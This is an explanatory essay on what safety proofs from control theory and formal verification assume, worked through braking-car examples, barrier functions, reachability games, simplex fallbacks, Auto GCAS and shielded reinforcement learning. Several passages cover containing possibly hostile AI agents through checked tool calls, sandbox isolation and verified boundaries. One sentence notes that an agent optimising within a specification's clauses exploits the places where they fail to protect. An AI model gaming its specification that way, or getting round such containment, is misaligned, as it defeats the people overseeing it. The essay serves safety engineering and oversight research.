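# Safety guarantees from control theory and formal verification: what they assume and when they hold

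## What a safety guarantee says and what it takes for granted

A safety guarantee is a proof that a system meets a specification, or breaks it with at most a stated probability, as long as listed assumptions hold. The specification formally defines acceptable behaviours or outcomes, for example, that two aircraft keep their distance, a robot never runs into a wall, or a purchasing program stays within its budget. Such proofs come mainly from control theory, which studies how to steer physical systems, and from formal verification, which applies mathematical logic to programs. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists ground robots, railways and the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X among the applications. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that high-risk AI systems also carry quantitative guarantees,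 each relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions.

### The conditional form

Every guarantee is an if-then statement. If the starting state, the environment and the machine are as the proof assumes, then the specification holds. Platzer writes this as P → [α]Q, which means that if the condition P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of α. Here α is a program that describes both the controller and its physical surroundings, including differential equations. Some assumptions are therefore explicit in P, but others are part of α, and a reader who looks only at the conclusion will miss them.

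Platzer's bouncing ball shows how easy it is to overlook an assumption. A ball that starts at height H will rise above H if it already has upward speed at time zero, or if it leaves the ground faster than it arrived. To make it provable that the ball stays between the ground and H, Platzer assumes that it starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards, and that each bounce exactly reverses the velocity. When P is false, the formula P → [α]Q is still true, but nothing about Q follows from it.

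A probabilistic guarantee has the same form but a weaker conclusion. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include uncertainty about the model in the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this minimum probability is about 37 per cent.

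### What control theory, formal verification and constrained learning prove

A control theorist typically proves that a controller can keep a system inside a safe set of states against every disturbance of limited size. A disturbance is any influence that the controller does not choose, such as wind, sensor noise or another agent's move. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, simulate a vehicle passing between round obstacles with only noisy readings of its position. They use 500 practice runs to measure how much the vehicle's estimate of its state differs from its true state, and enlarge the obstacles accordingly. They then correct unsafe commands with a barrier function, a certificate that tracks the remaining safety margin. Their theorem gives the vehicle at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the obstacles throughout a five-second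 run. It relies on seven numbered assumptions, including that the next run comes from the same statistical process as the practice runs.

Formal verification proves that, within a model of a program and its surroundings, every run of the program meets the specification. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies it to AI agents that spend money and send documents. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that, whatever the tool returns, the call respects the agreed clauses, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros. If the proof fails the check, the call does not run. The paper's theorem covers every agent, including hostile ones, because its assumptions concern the tools, the records and the barriers around the agent, not the agent's motives.

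In reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, and constrained learning adds limits on what it may do. Adding a limit as another term in the optimisation may make violations rarer, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that such methods do not in general preserve a safety condition under all behaviours of the environment. A stronger method puts a verified filter between the learner and the machine. The proof then covers the set of permitted actions, and the learner may pick any of them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives such a proof for braking against a force that varies with position. The proof assumes that the force changes by no more than a fixed amount per metre, since otherwise a measurement at one place would put no limit on the force ten metres further on.

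### A car that must stop

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration B stops in a distance of v²/(2B), which here is 400/12, or 33.3 metres. A rule that starts full braking when the gap is 35 metres stops the car 1.7 metres short of the obstacle.

*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) works through the same problem with a stop sign as the obstacle. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the requirement. For the car it is p + v²/(2B) ≤ S, where p is the car's position, v²/(2B) is its stopping distance, and S is the obstacle's position. The condition holds at the start because the left side is 0 + 33.3 and S is 35. Under full braking the position grows at rate v while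 the stopping distance shrinks at rate v, so their sum stays constant. Because a stopping distance is never negative, the condition implies p ≤ S at every moment until the car stops, which completes the proof.

The invariant has to be stricter than "the car has not hit anything yet", because a filter that blocked only commands leading straight into a collision would let the car come within ten metres of the obstacle at full speed, too close for any command to prevent a collision. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* raises this objection to safety filters that lack a plan for the steps ahead.

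If the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s², the car needs 400/4, or 100 metres, to stop. It starts to brake 35 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 16 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to roads that allow 6 m/s², and this one does not. A runtime monitor, a component that compares observations with the world model during operation, could detect the weak deceleration as soon as the car brakes, but by then the car is 65 metres short of the distance it needs, so the check has to come earlier. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, asks that a vehicle continuously determine whether the conditions of its validation still hold and, if they do not, what that means for safe operation.

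### Six assumptions

The wet road violates one of the six assumptions behind the car's guarantee. All six also appear, under various names, in guarantees for AI agents.

A safety guarantee assumes a causal order, which specifies who acts when and what each has seen by then. The car measures the gap, its software orders braking, and then wind, road and other drivers affect the result. Another driver may react to braking that has begun, but not to braking that the software will order a second later. Jahanshahi and Chen express this as a condition on signals. If two control signals agree up to some moment, the disturbances in response to them must also agree up to that moment. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, state the order for an AI agent whose tool calls pass through supervising software. The agent proposes an action, the software observes the proposal and intervenes, and then the disturbance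 occurs. For every proposal there must be an intervention that is safe against every disturbance. The problem would be much easier if the software could see the disturbance before choosing, but a proof that assumed this would not establish safety when the disturbance comes afterwards.

An environment is lawful if its responses follow a rule, or stay within a set of rules, that the world model contains for the whole period covered. In the car's model, the brakes reduce speed at a constant rate and the obstacle stays where it is. The model has no rule for a parked lorry that starts to reverse. Responses can also depend on history that the model leaves out. Brakes that are hot from a long descent grip less than cold ones at the same position and speed, so a model that tracks only position and speed misses this difference. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents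 via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reduces an agent's whole transcript to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to files, and assumes that the rest of the transcript adds no information about what will happen next.

Even if the rule is correct, the guarantee holds only while uncertainty stays within the modelled bounds. The wet road violates that assumption because it allows braking at only 2 m/s², and the proof needs at least 6. Someone has to choose such bounds. For traffic, an IEEE standard sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, so it doesn't cover a driver who does something nobody could reasonably foresee. IEEE's working group on automated-driving behaviour published the standard in April 2022 and has since completed an amendment.

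The interface is the set of channels through which the proof assumes the system can affect the world. The car's model gives the software a single channel, acceleration along a straight line. If the software can also steer, it may avoid the obstacle by swerving into a cyclist, and no theorem about p and v rules that out. Ciliberto and colleagues call their version of this assumption isolation, meaning that the agent acts only through checked calls and cannot bypass them through files, network connections or shared memory. They would usually enforce this by running the agent in a sandbox. *Containment Verification* (2026) likewise requires every external effect the agent can have to pass through one verified boundary.

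The running machine also has to match the one in the proof. The proof assumes the brakes act the instant the gap reaches 35 metres. If the electronics take a tenth of a second, the car travels two metres before braking, needs 35.3 metres to stop, and hits the obstacle even on a dry road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a verification of distance rules for self-driving cars, treats whether the implementation matches the model as a separate question that remains after the safety proof. The theorem in *Containment Verification* is about a mathematical state machine, not the Python code that runs, and the state machine leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware.

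Finally, the specification has to capture what people mean by safe, an assumption that Ciliberto and colleagues call adequacy. The requirement p ≤ S holds even if the car stops so abruptly that the one behind runs into it, or if the car never moves. The tutorial by Quesel and colleagues gives two formal versions of "the car never travels backwards", one about its velocity and one about its position relative to the start. A car that drives forward ten metres and rolls back five satisfies only the version about position. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an agent which optimises within the specification's clauses exploits the places where those clauses fail to give the intended protection.

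A proof relates a system to a model, as Ciliberto and colleagues stress, but it cannot relate the model to the world, which takes measurement, testing and inspection. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) treats robots and obstacles as points in its safety analyses and acknowledges that any model deviates from the real system to some extent. The deviation matters if it can make a state that is safe in the model unsafe in the real system.

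### Determinism, lawfulness and predictability

An environment can satisfy the assumption of lawfulness without being deterministic. A model is deterministic if the current state and the action fix the next state, which is essentially the definition in *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008). A nondeterministic model lists several possible next states without giving them probabilities, so a proof must cover them all. A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to the possible next states, and a proof about it usually gives an upper limit on the chance of failure.

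An engineer can model the same car's brakes as delivering exactly 6 m/s², as delivering anything between 6 and 9 m/s², or as falling below 6 m/s² on one approach in a thousand. Under the second model, the car stops somewhere between 22.2 and 33.3 metres, and nobody can calculate exactly where. The 35-metre rule is as safe as before, because the proof uses the worst case. Under the third model, the rule fails on at most one approach in a thousand.

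Determinism is a modelling choice. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that it is a property of models, not of physical systems, and *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) models the same pair of planets both deterministically and probabilistically. Platzer considers nondeterminism crucial wherever other agents are present, because it is hard to know what the car in front will do and when. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way. The model would include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier, the procedure that checks the system against the specification, would have to check every one.

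Predictability concerns what somebody can work out in advance. *Causal Determinism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes determinism and predictability as "simply not logically connected". A chaotic system may follow exact laws and still be impossible to forecast, because tiny differences in its starting state grow. Parts of an indeterministic world may also be easy to forecast. Determinism would not have helped the car either, because a wet road can follow exact physical laws, including a rule that the engineer left out of the model. The entry reports a similar point from the philosopher Jenann Ismael, that even a full description of the world at one moment fixes the future only with the added clause "and nothing else", which excludes anything missing from the description that could interfere.

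### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that breaks the specification in the model, and complete if it certifies every system that meets the specification. Quesel and colleagues note that full automation is provably impossible for systems that mix computer control with continuous motion, because no algorithm can confirm every true safety claim without also confirming false ones. Their tool, KeYmaera, is sound but needs human help when its automatic search fails.

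A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so a safety proof about the model also holds for the real system. The drawback is false alarms. An engineer who is unsure of the weather might allow any deceleration from 2 to 9 m/s². The 35-metre rule then fails the check, even though it is safe on a dry road, and the car has to start braking at 100 metres. If the range extends down to zero, no distance is enough. The guarantee is then vacuous, meaning that it is true but useless, because the model is so broad that no useful action can pass the check.

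Zhong and Zhu prove that simplifying a model of an AI agent can make safety impossible to certify, even if the model includes every action the agent could propose. An agent may propose different actions in the same situation, depending on what happened earlier. If the model drops that history and lists only the possible proposals, the supervising software needs a single response to each proposal that is safe for every history, and there may be none. In one construction with only two histories and two proposals, the set of states that the software can certify shrinks from the entire workable region to nothing.

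### The positions in dispute

Control engineers and researchers who put verified limits on learning agents hold that they can prove a system safe if they know its dynamics to within bounds. Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI want to extend such proofs to highly capable AI systems, using a world model broad enough to cover the harms at stake. Practical sceptics answer that the proofs apply to models rather than real systems, and that nobody can build a good enough model for the harms people fear most. Others argue that a general safety guarantee for AI is impossible in principle, however good the models become.

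## The control engineers' case: safety is provable when the dynamics are known within bounds

Control engineers can keep a machine safe without predicting exactly what it or its surroundings will do. If they know limits such as how hard it can brake and how strong the wind can get, they can choose commands that are safe whatever happens within those limits. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) design a cruise control this way in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Their car follows another whose driver may speed up or brake at any moment, and they assume only a limit on how sharply that driver can do either.

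### From a safety margin to a limit on commands

The method starts with a function h of the system's state, the barrier function, which is zero or positive on a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. The set is forward invariant if every run that starts in it stays in it. By Nagumo's theorem, a classical result about differential equations, this holds exactly when h is not falling at any point where it equals zero. The theorem puts no limit on how fast a system may approach the edge of the set, so a controller that obeyed only this rule could rush towards the edge and then have to change its command abruptly. Some earlier barrier methods went to the other extreme and required that h never fall at all, which would forbid a car to use up any of its spare distance. Ames and colleagues let the margin shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. In its simplest form, with a positive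 constant α, their condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Multiplying h by e^(αt) shows why this is enough. The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never falls and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). A margin that starts positive can keep shrinking but never reaches zero, and with α = 0.5 per second it loses at most 39 per cent of its value in any second. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse, that if a closed and bounded set is forward invariant, then a condition of this type holds on it, with a suitable function of h in place of αh.

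For the car that must stop before an obstacle, the margin is the gap minus the stopping distance, h = gap − v²/(2b), where b is the braking that the car can always deliver. The gap shrinks at rate v. If the car brakes at u, its stopping distance shrinks at rate vu/b. So dh/dt = −v + vu/b, and the condition becomes

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v).

With a gap of 50 metres, a speed of 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5, the stopping distance is 33.3 metres, so h is 16.7 metres. The car must then brake at 6 × (1 − 8.33/20), or 3.5 m/s², at least. At the same speed, it need not brake at all if the gap is 73.3 metres, and it must brake at the full 6 m/s² if the gap is 33.3 metres. The rule of braking fully at 35 metres is also safe, but it does nothing until the gap has shrunk almost to the stopping distance.

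The designer can choose α freely within limits. With α = 0.1 the car would have to brake at 5.5 m/s² at the 50-metre point, and with α = 2 it could still accelerate there at up to 4 m/s². Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe high values as less restrictive but more myopic.

A safety filter applies the inequality to commands from any source, such as a driver or a learned program. It passes on any command that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the nearest command that does. Ames and colleagues compute the replacement with a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve hundreds of times a second. In their program, keeping a safe distance is a hard constraint, but the car may fall short of its desired speed. In one simulation, the car starts 150 metres behind a slower one, with a desired speed of 22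 m/s. It reaches that speed while the road ahead is clear, then slows to match the car in front, and the distance between them in metres never drops below 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second.

Engineers handle uncertainty by assuming the worst case, so they need to know only the limit of a disturbance, not its value at each moment. Suppose a slope or tailwind can accelerate the car forwards by up to 1 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² is then certain to slow the car by at least 5 m/s², so the stopping distance from 20 m/s becomes 40 metres and h at the 50-metre point falls to 10. The filter has to command at least 4.75 m/s², compared with 3.5 on a calm, level road. If the disturbance turns out to be zero, the car has braked harder than it had to.

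### Conditions for the set to stay invariant

The theorem of Ames and colleagues requires the equations of motion and the controller to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state changes the motion or the command by at most a proportionate amount. This ensures that the equations have a single solution, which the proof needs, and it avoids chattering, in which a command flips rapidly between extremes. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that the condition must also hold at states slightly outside the safe set. There h is negative, so dh/dt ≥ −αh forces it to rise, and a system that has slipped out moves back. A similar argument covers small disturbances that the engineer left out of the model. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a somewhat larger set stays invariant despite these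 disturbances, so the system leaves the original set by only a small amount.

The actuators must be able to carry out the commands. In the cruise-control simulation, the first controller had no limit on wheel force, and it braked and accelerated beyond the usual comfort limits. Ames and colleagues therefore replaced the simple distance rule with barriers that account for the available braking. The car's h already does this by subtracting the stopping distance, so as long as h is not negative, the filter never commands more than b. In their lane-keeping example, the car may stray 0.9 metres from the centre of its lane, and the margin is likewise the distance left to that limit minus the distance the car needs to stop its sideways motion. For systems in which the command affects the margin only indirectly, through several stages, they had no general construction that respected actuator limits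 and called the problem open. They also could not guarantee that their optimised command stays Lipschitz once force limits are added.

The controller must also know the state accurately enough. If the car's sensor may overstate the gap by two metres, the filter has to treat a reading of 50 metres as 48, and the minimum braking rises from 3.5 to 3.8 m/s². Errors also grow between measurements. Jahanshahi and Chen calibrate their error bound on practice runs and let it widen exponentially between samples, at a rate that depends on how sensitive the system is. A wider bound shrinks the set of states they can certify. Calibration also requires the true state, which the vehicle will not have in operation.

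### A game against the worst disturbance

The engineer has to find h. School physics is enough for a car in a straight line, but the task can be hard for a general system. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the safe set by treating safety as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbance. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. The analyst first replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the robot hits the obstacle with a question of degree, such as how close it comes. She then solves an equation for the value of the game, which is the smallest margin that will occur if both sides play as well as they can. Finally, she identifies the states with a positive value, from which the controller can keep the system safe.

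In discrete time the equation is short. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, write it as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) },

where g(x) is the present margin and f(x, u, d) is the next state after command u and disturbance d. The value is thus the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the value that the best command can secure at the next step against the worst disturbance. For the car with a possible push of 1 m/s², the best play is full braking and the worst disturbance is a constant full push. The smallest gap that results is gap − v²/10, the same function that the stopping-distance argument gave. In this case the game confirms what the engineer could work out by hand.

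A standard solver divides each state variable into a grid, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the car's gap and speed require 10,000 grid points, and a system with twelve variables would require 10²⁴.

Oh and colleagues avoid the grid by training neural networks to estimate the values. Training needs only a simulator that returns the next state, not the equations of motion. In a test on a real four-legged robot, the method got the robot to jump a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay safe. In simulation, a filter that only avoided failure left the robot's hind legs on the starting side, and one that aimed to reach the far side safely, but not to stay safe afterwards, let it fail on landing. The theorem assumes exact values, but the robot used learned ones, so the proof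 does not automatically extend to the jump. The successful jump is evidence that the approximation was good enough for that task.

### Who moves first

The outcome of the game depends on what each side knows when it acts. Suppose a drone must stay within half a metre of the centre of a shaft. Every second, its thruster moves it one metre left or right, and a gust does the same. Only its position at the end of each second counts. If the gust comes first and the drone can measure it, the thruster can cancel it, so the drone is safe from any starting position in that range. If the thruster must fire first, the gust can push in the same direction and leave the drone at least 1.5 metres from the centre. With the same thruster and the same wind, the set of starting positions that can be kept safe has shrunk from the whole range to nothing.

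Reachability analysis uses non-anticipative strategies to fix the order in which the control and the disturbance are chosen. A strategy γ maps each control signal a to a disturbance signal γ[a]. It is non-anticipative if the disturbance never depends on future control, so that two control signals that agree up to some time are mapped to disturbance signals that also agree up to that time. A state belongs to the safe set if, for every such strategy, some control signal avoids failure.

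In *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025), the disturbance player first chooses a strategy, which is a rule for responding to the control player, and the control player then chooses a signal. The disturbance therefore acts at each instant with knowledge of the current command, which Hirsch and colleagues call its "instantaneous advantage". This makes the proof cautious, because a safe set computed this way is also safe against a disturbance, such as wind, that does not respond to the controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009) instead gives the strategy to the player who wants to reach a target, so that player responds to the opponent.

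The order often makes no difference. If the drone and the gust move in steps of ten centimetres, ten times a second, with the thruster still going first, a thruster that always pushes towards the centre keeps the drone in the shaft, because the gust can at most cancel each push. In continuous time, the order makes no difference if the Isaacs condition holds, which *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) assumes. Under this condition, the best rate of progress that the controller can secure against the worst disturbance is the same whichever side chooses first. The condition holds when the effects of command and disturbance simply add up, but it can fail when the disturbance changes what a command does. For example, suppose an attacker can swap left and right on a thruster that is always on. A controller that sees the swap first can reverse its command. If the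 attacker responds to the command instead, every thrust pushes the drone outwards, and shorter steps do not help.

Even specialists have missed assumptions here. Hirsch and colleagues show that well-known theorems for determining the safe set from the value function omit one of two conditions. One is that the velocities the disturbance can produce form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible velocities is also possible. The other is that the set of failures is closed, meaning it contains its boundary. In their first counterexample, the standard theorem implies that a state is unsafe although the controller can avoid the obstacle from there. In the second, a theorem about reaching a target implies that the controller can succeed from a state where the disturbance can prevent it. Both errors concern states whose value is exactly zero, so a designer who requires a strictly positive margin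 avoids them, and Hirsch and colleagues advise practitioners not to worry.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted fallback

A harmless-looking action can lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The simplex design addresses it without having to predict everything a complicated controller will do. It pairs that untrusted controller with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified. At each step, a monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after one more step under the untrusted controller. If it could, the untrusted command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

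Suppose the car's software chooses a command every tenth of a second, and the fallback is full braking at 6 m/s². The car is 36 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. If the untrusted controller's command would hold the speed, the gap after one step will be 34 metres and the stopping distance 33.3, so the monitor allows it. If the command would accelerate the car at 3 m/s², the gap will again be about 34 metres, but the stopping distance will be 34.3. The monitor blocks that command and the fallback brakes immediately, which takes 33.3 of the 36 metres available.

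The proof is by induction. The system starts in a state from which the fallback can recover, and each approved step leads to another such state, so the fallback can still recover if the next step is refused. The engineer has to predict the untrusted controller's effect for only a tenth of a second, because the fallback's own proof covers what happens after that. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

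A better fallback gives the untrusted controller more freedom. If the fallback braked at only 3 m/s², it would need 66.7 metres to stop, and the monitor would step in at twice the distance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three recent designs of this kind (Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper) by the states in which each leaves the original controller alone. The fallback also needs a safe state it can reach. A car can stop on an empty road, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying.

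### When a filter keeps its constraint and loses the machine

A filter protects only the quantity in its constraint. Choi and colleagues show that it may drive other parts of the system out of control, even when the original controller would have kept them stable. In their simplest example the system has three state variables, which obey

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃,

and the safety requirement is x₁ ≥ 0. An ordinary feedback controller brings all three variables to rest, whether a is −1 or 1. With the filter added, the system still settles when a = −1. When a = 1, x₁ stays nonnegative as required but x₃ grows without limit.

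This happens because the filter keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ at zero or above, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, cannot be negative. With a = 1 this gives dx₃/dt ≥ x₃, so once x₃ is positive it grows at least exponentially. Only a negative value of 3x₁ + x₂ could bring it back down, and the filter prevents that. Choi and colleagues add that the filter intervenes even when the original controller meets the requirement, because x₁ is falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

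They propose minimum-phase conditions, a term from older feedback control theory. Roughly, while the filter enforces its constraint, the variables outside the constraint must settle down, or some permitted command must be able to make them settle. In a linear system with a single input, these variables must be stable by themselves, as x₃ is when a = −1. They conclude that the designer must not use the filter if the condition fails, as it does when a = 1.

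Meeting the condition does not make every filter safe. In a second example, a cart balances a pole that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. A naive filter keeps the pole within its limit while the cart drifts away. A controller designed to steady the cart as well keeps everything bounded if the barrier condition is permissive enough to let it act quickly. In simulation, a rate of 10 was enough, but at a rate of 2 the cart still drifted. A second input can also help, because one input can hold the constraint while the other steadies the rest of the system. All these results assume that the controller can apply unlimited force, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real limits may make stabilisation harder. The engineers' guarantee still holds, but the designer has to check the whole state, including the parts that nobody considered relevant to safety.

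### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a working example of the fallback idea. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists the typical causes as loss of consciousness from high g-forces, disorientation and fixation on a target. The pilot takes the place of the untrusted controller, and the fallback is a manoeuvre that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. According to Defence Blog, the system runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

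The US Air Force began retrofitting its F-16 Block 40 and 50 fleets with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year, and the system saved two others within four months of entering service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the system recovered the F-16 of one survivor, a trainee from an allied country who had passed out under g-forces.

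The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. This is the developer's figure, and the count of saves does not establish it, because that count leaves out cases in which the system failed or intervened without need. Still, a dozen recoveries in real emergencies are strong evidence that the design works in practice. Its use is also spreading. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. According to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026), Lockheed Martin will supply Israel's defence ministry with a system that can take control of an F-16 in an emergency.

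Avoiding collisions with the ground suits the method unusually well because the ground does not move or respond to the aircraft, engineers know how an F-16 flies, and one short manoeuvre is usually enough to restore safety. The system's domain is correspondingly narrow, and most aircraft losses fall outside it. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26 per cent of aircraft losses to controlled flight into terrain. The other causes include mid-air collisions, in which the other aircraft moves and may react. The developers built a separate system, Auto ACAS, to deal with these.

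## The case for constraining what a learning agent may do

Auto GCAS protects an F-16 without a model of the pilot's mind because it needs only a model of what the aircraft can still do. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning take the same approach to learning programs. Nobody can check in advance everything a large neural network might do, but engineers can often list its possible actions and decide which are acceptable without understanding how the network chooses among them. The strength of the guarantee depends on the constraint. A limit on average harm still allows an occasional disaster, while a check on each action can rule disasters out but requires a model of the environment.

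### A limit on average cost

The standard framework for learning under limits is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, such as a charge of 1 for every step that a robot spends in a forbidden area. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In the notation of *LOCU* (2026), with a single cost, the task is to find

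max over π of J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ b,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and b is the limit. Both totals usually discount the future, so a cost at step t counts only γᵗ times its size, with γ slightly below 1.

The standard limit applies to expected cost, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also explains, so a policy can meet it and still cause rare disasters. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other. Its average cost is 1, so it meets a limit of 1 just as well as a policy with a cost of 1 in every episode. If a cost of 1 is a scratch and a cost of 100 is a serious injury, most people would not consider the two policies equally safe. Discounting can also hide harm. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only about 0.66 to the total.

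*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that under such a limit there may be no deterministic optimal policy, so the search has to include randomised ones. Suppose one route has a reward and a cost of 0, and another has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2. If the limit on expected cost is 1, the best policy takes each route half the time. Its expected reward is 5 and its expected cost is 1, but half its episodes have a cost of 2, twice the limit.

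A designer can get a stronger guarantee by setting the cost of an episode to 1 if somebody is injured and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The expected cost is then the probability of an injury, so a limit of 0.001 guarantees at most a 0.1 per cent chance of injury per episode, provided the policy meets the limit.

### What training delivers

For a finite model with known probabilities, linear programming can find the optimal policy, and that policy meets the limit by construction. This requires that at least one policy can meet the limit, which *LOCU* assumes explicitly as the Slater condition. Neural-network policies for robots are too complicated for an exact solution, so training searches for a good policy through many small updates, using estimates from sample runs.

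Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to keep the cost near its limit throughout training. Each update chooses the best-looking policy within a distance δ of the current one. They prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

b + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, however, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so for these values the guarantee is vacuous. A smaller δ tightens the bound but slows learning. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would always respect the limit, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice. The algorithm they actually run adds further approximations and can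 produce a policy that breaks the limit, in which case it may need a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

The method nevertheless worked well in simulation. Robots of several shapes earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone, and the method kept the cost close to its limit. The experiments also tested a primal-dual method, which raises a penalty while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. That method usually met the limit by the end of training but not along the way, and in one test the cost surged during training. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. With a weight of 1, a four-legged robot incurred huge costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

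Later work has the same difficulty. *CSPO* (2026) describes how standard updates may overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) aims for updates that do not violate the constraints "by too much". The guarantee J_C(π) ≤ b therefore applies to the optimal policy in a correct model. For a trained policy, there is usually only a record of costs near the limit. A robot that learns in the real world causes real harm whenever it exceeds that limit.

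### Shielding: blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks every action from the first step of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts. The engineer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of how the environment may respond. An algorithm then solves a game like the one in reachability analysis, but with a finite number of states. It finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The shield permits an action only if every response the abstraction allows keeps the system in that region.

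One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the learner from opening the valve above 93 litres, since at 94 litres three seconds of maximum inflow could fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because at 3 litres a closed valve could let the tank run dry. Within these limits, the learner tries to save energy. Exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level is unknown, but the shield works without this information.

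The abstraction must be a sound overapproximation of every response that matters to the requirement, but it needs no probabilities or rewards. For the tank, it needs the ranges of inflow and outflow, and the shield needs a correct reading of the level. If the pipe can in fact deliver 3 litres a second, a tank at 93 litres can overflow even though the shield works as designed. The proof covers only environments that conform to the abstraction, so the game counts as won for the shield when the environment does something outside the abstraction.

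Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it must. Each blocked action could lead to a violation, whatever the learner did next, in at least one environment that fits both the abstraction and the observations so far. A shield that seems too strict therefore needs a more precise abstraction.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice after the learner has made it. Replacement also works for a policy that has finished training. If the shield replaces actions during training, it has to stay in place afterwards, because the learned policy may rely on it to turn unsafe choices into good ones.

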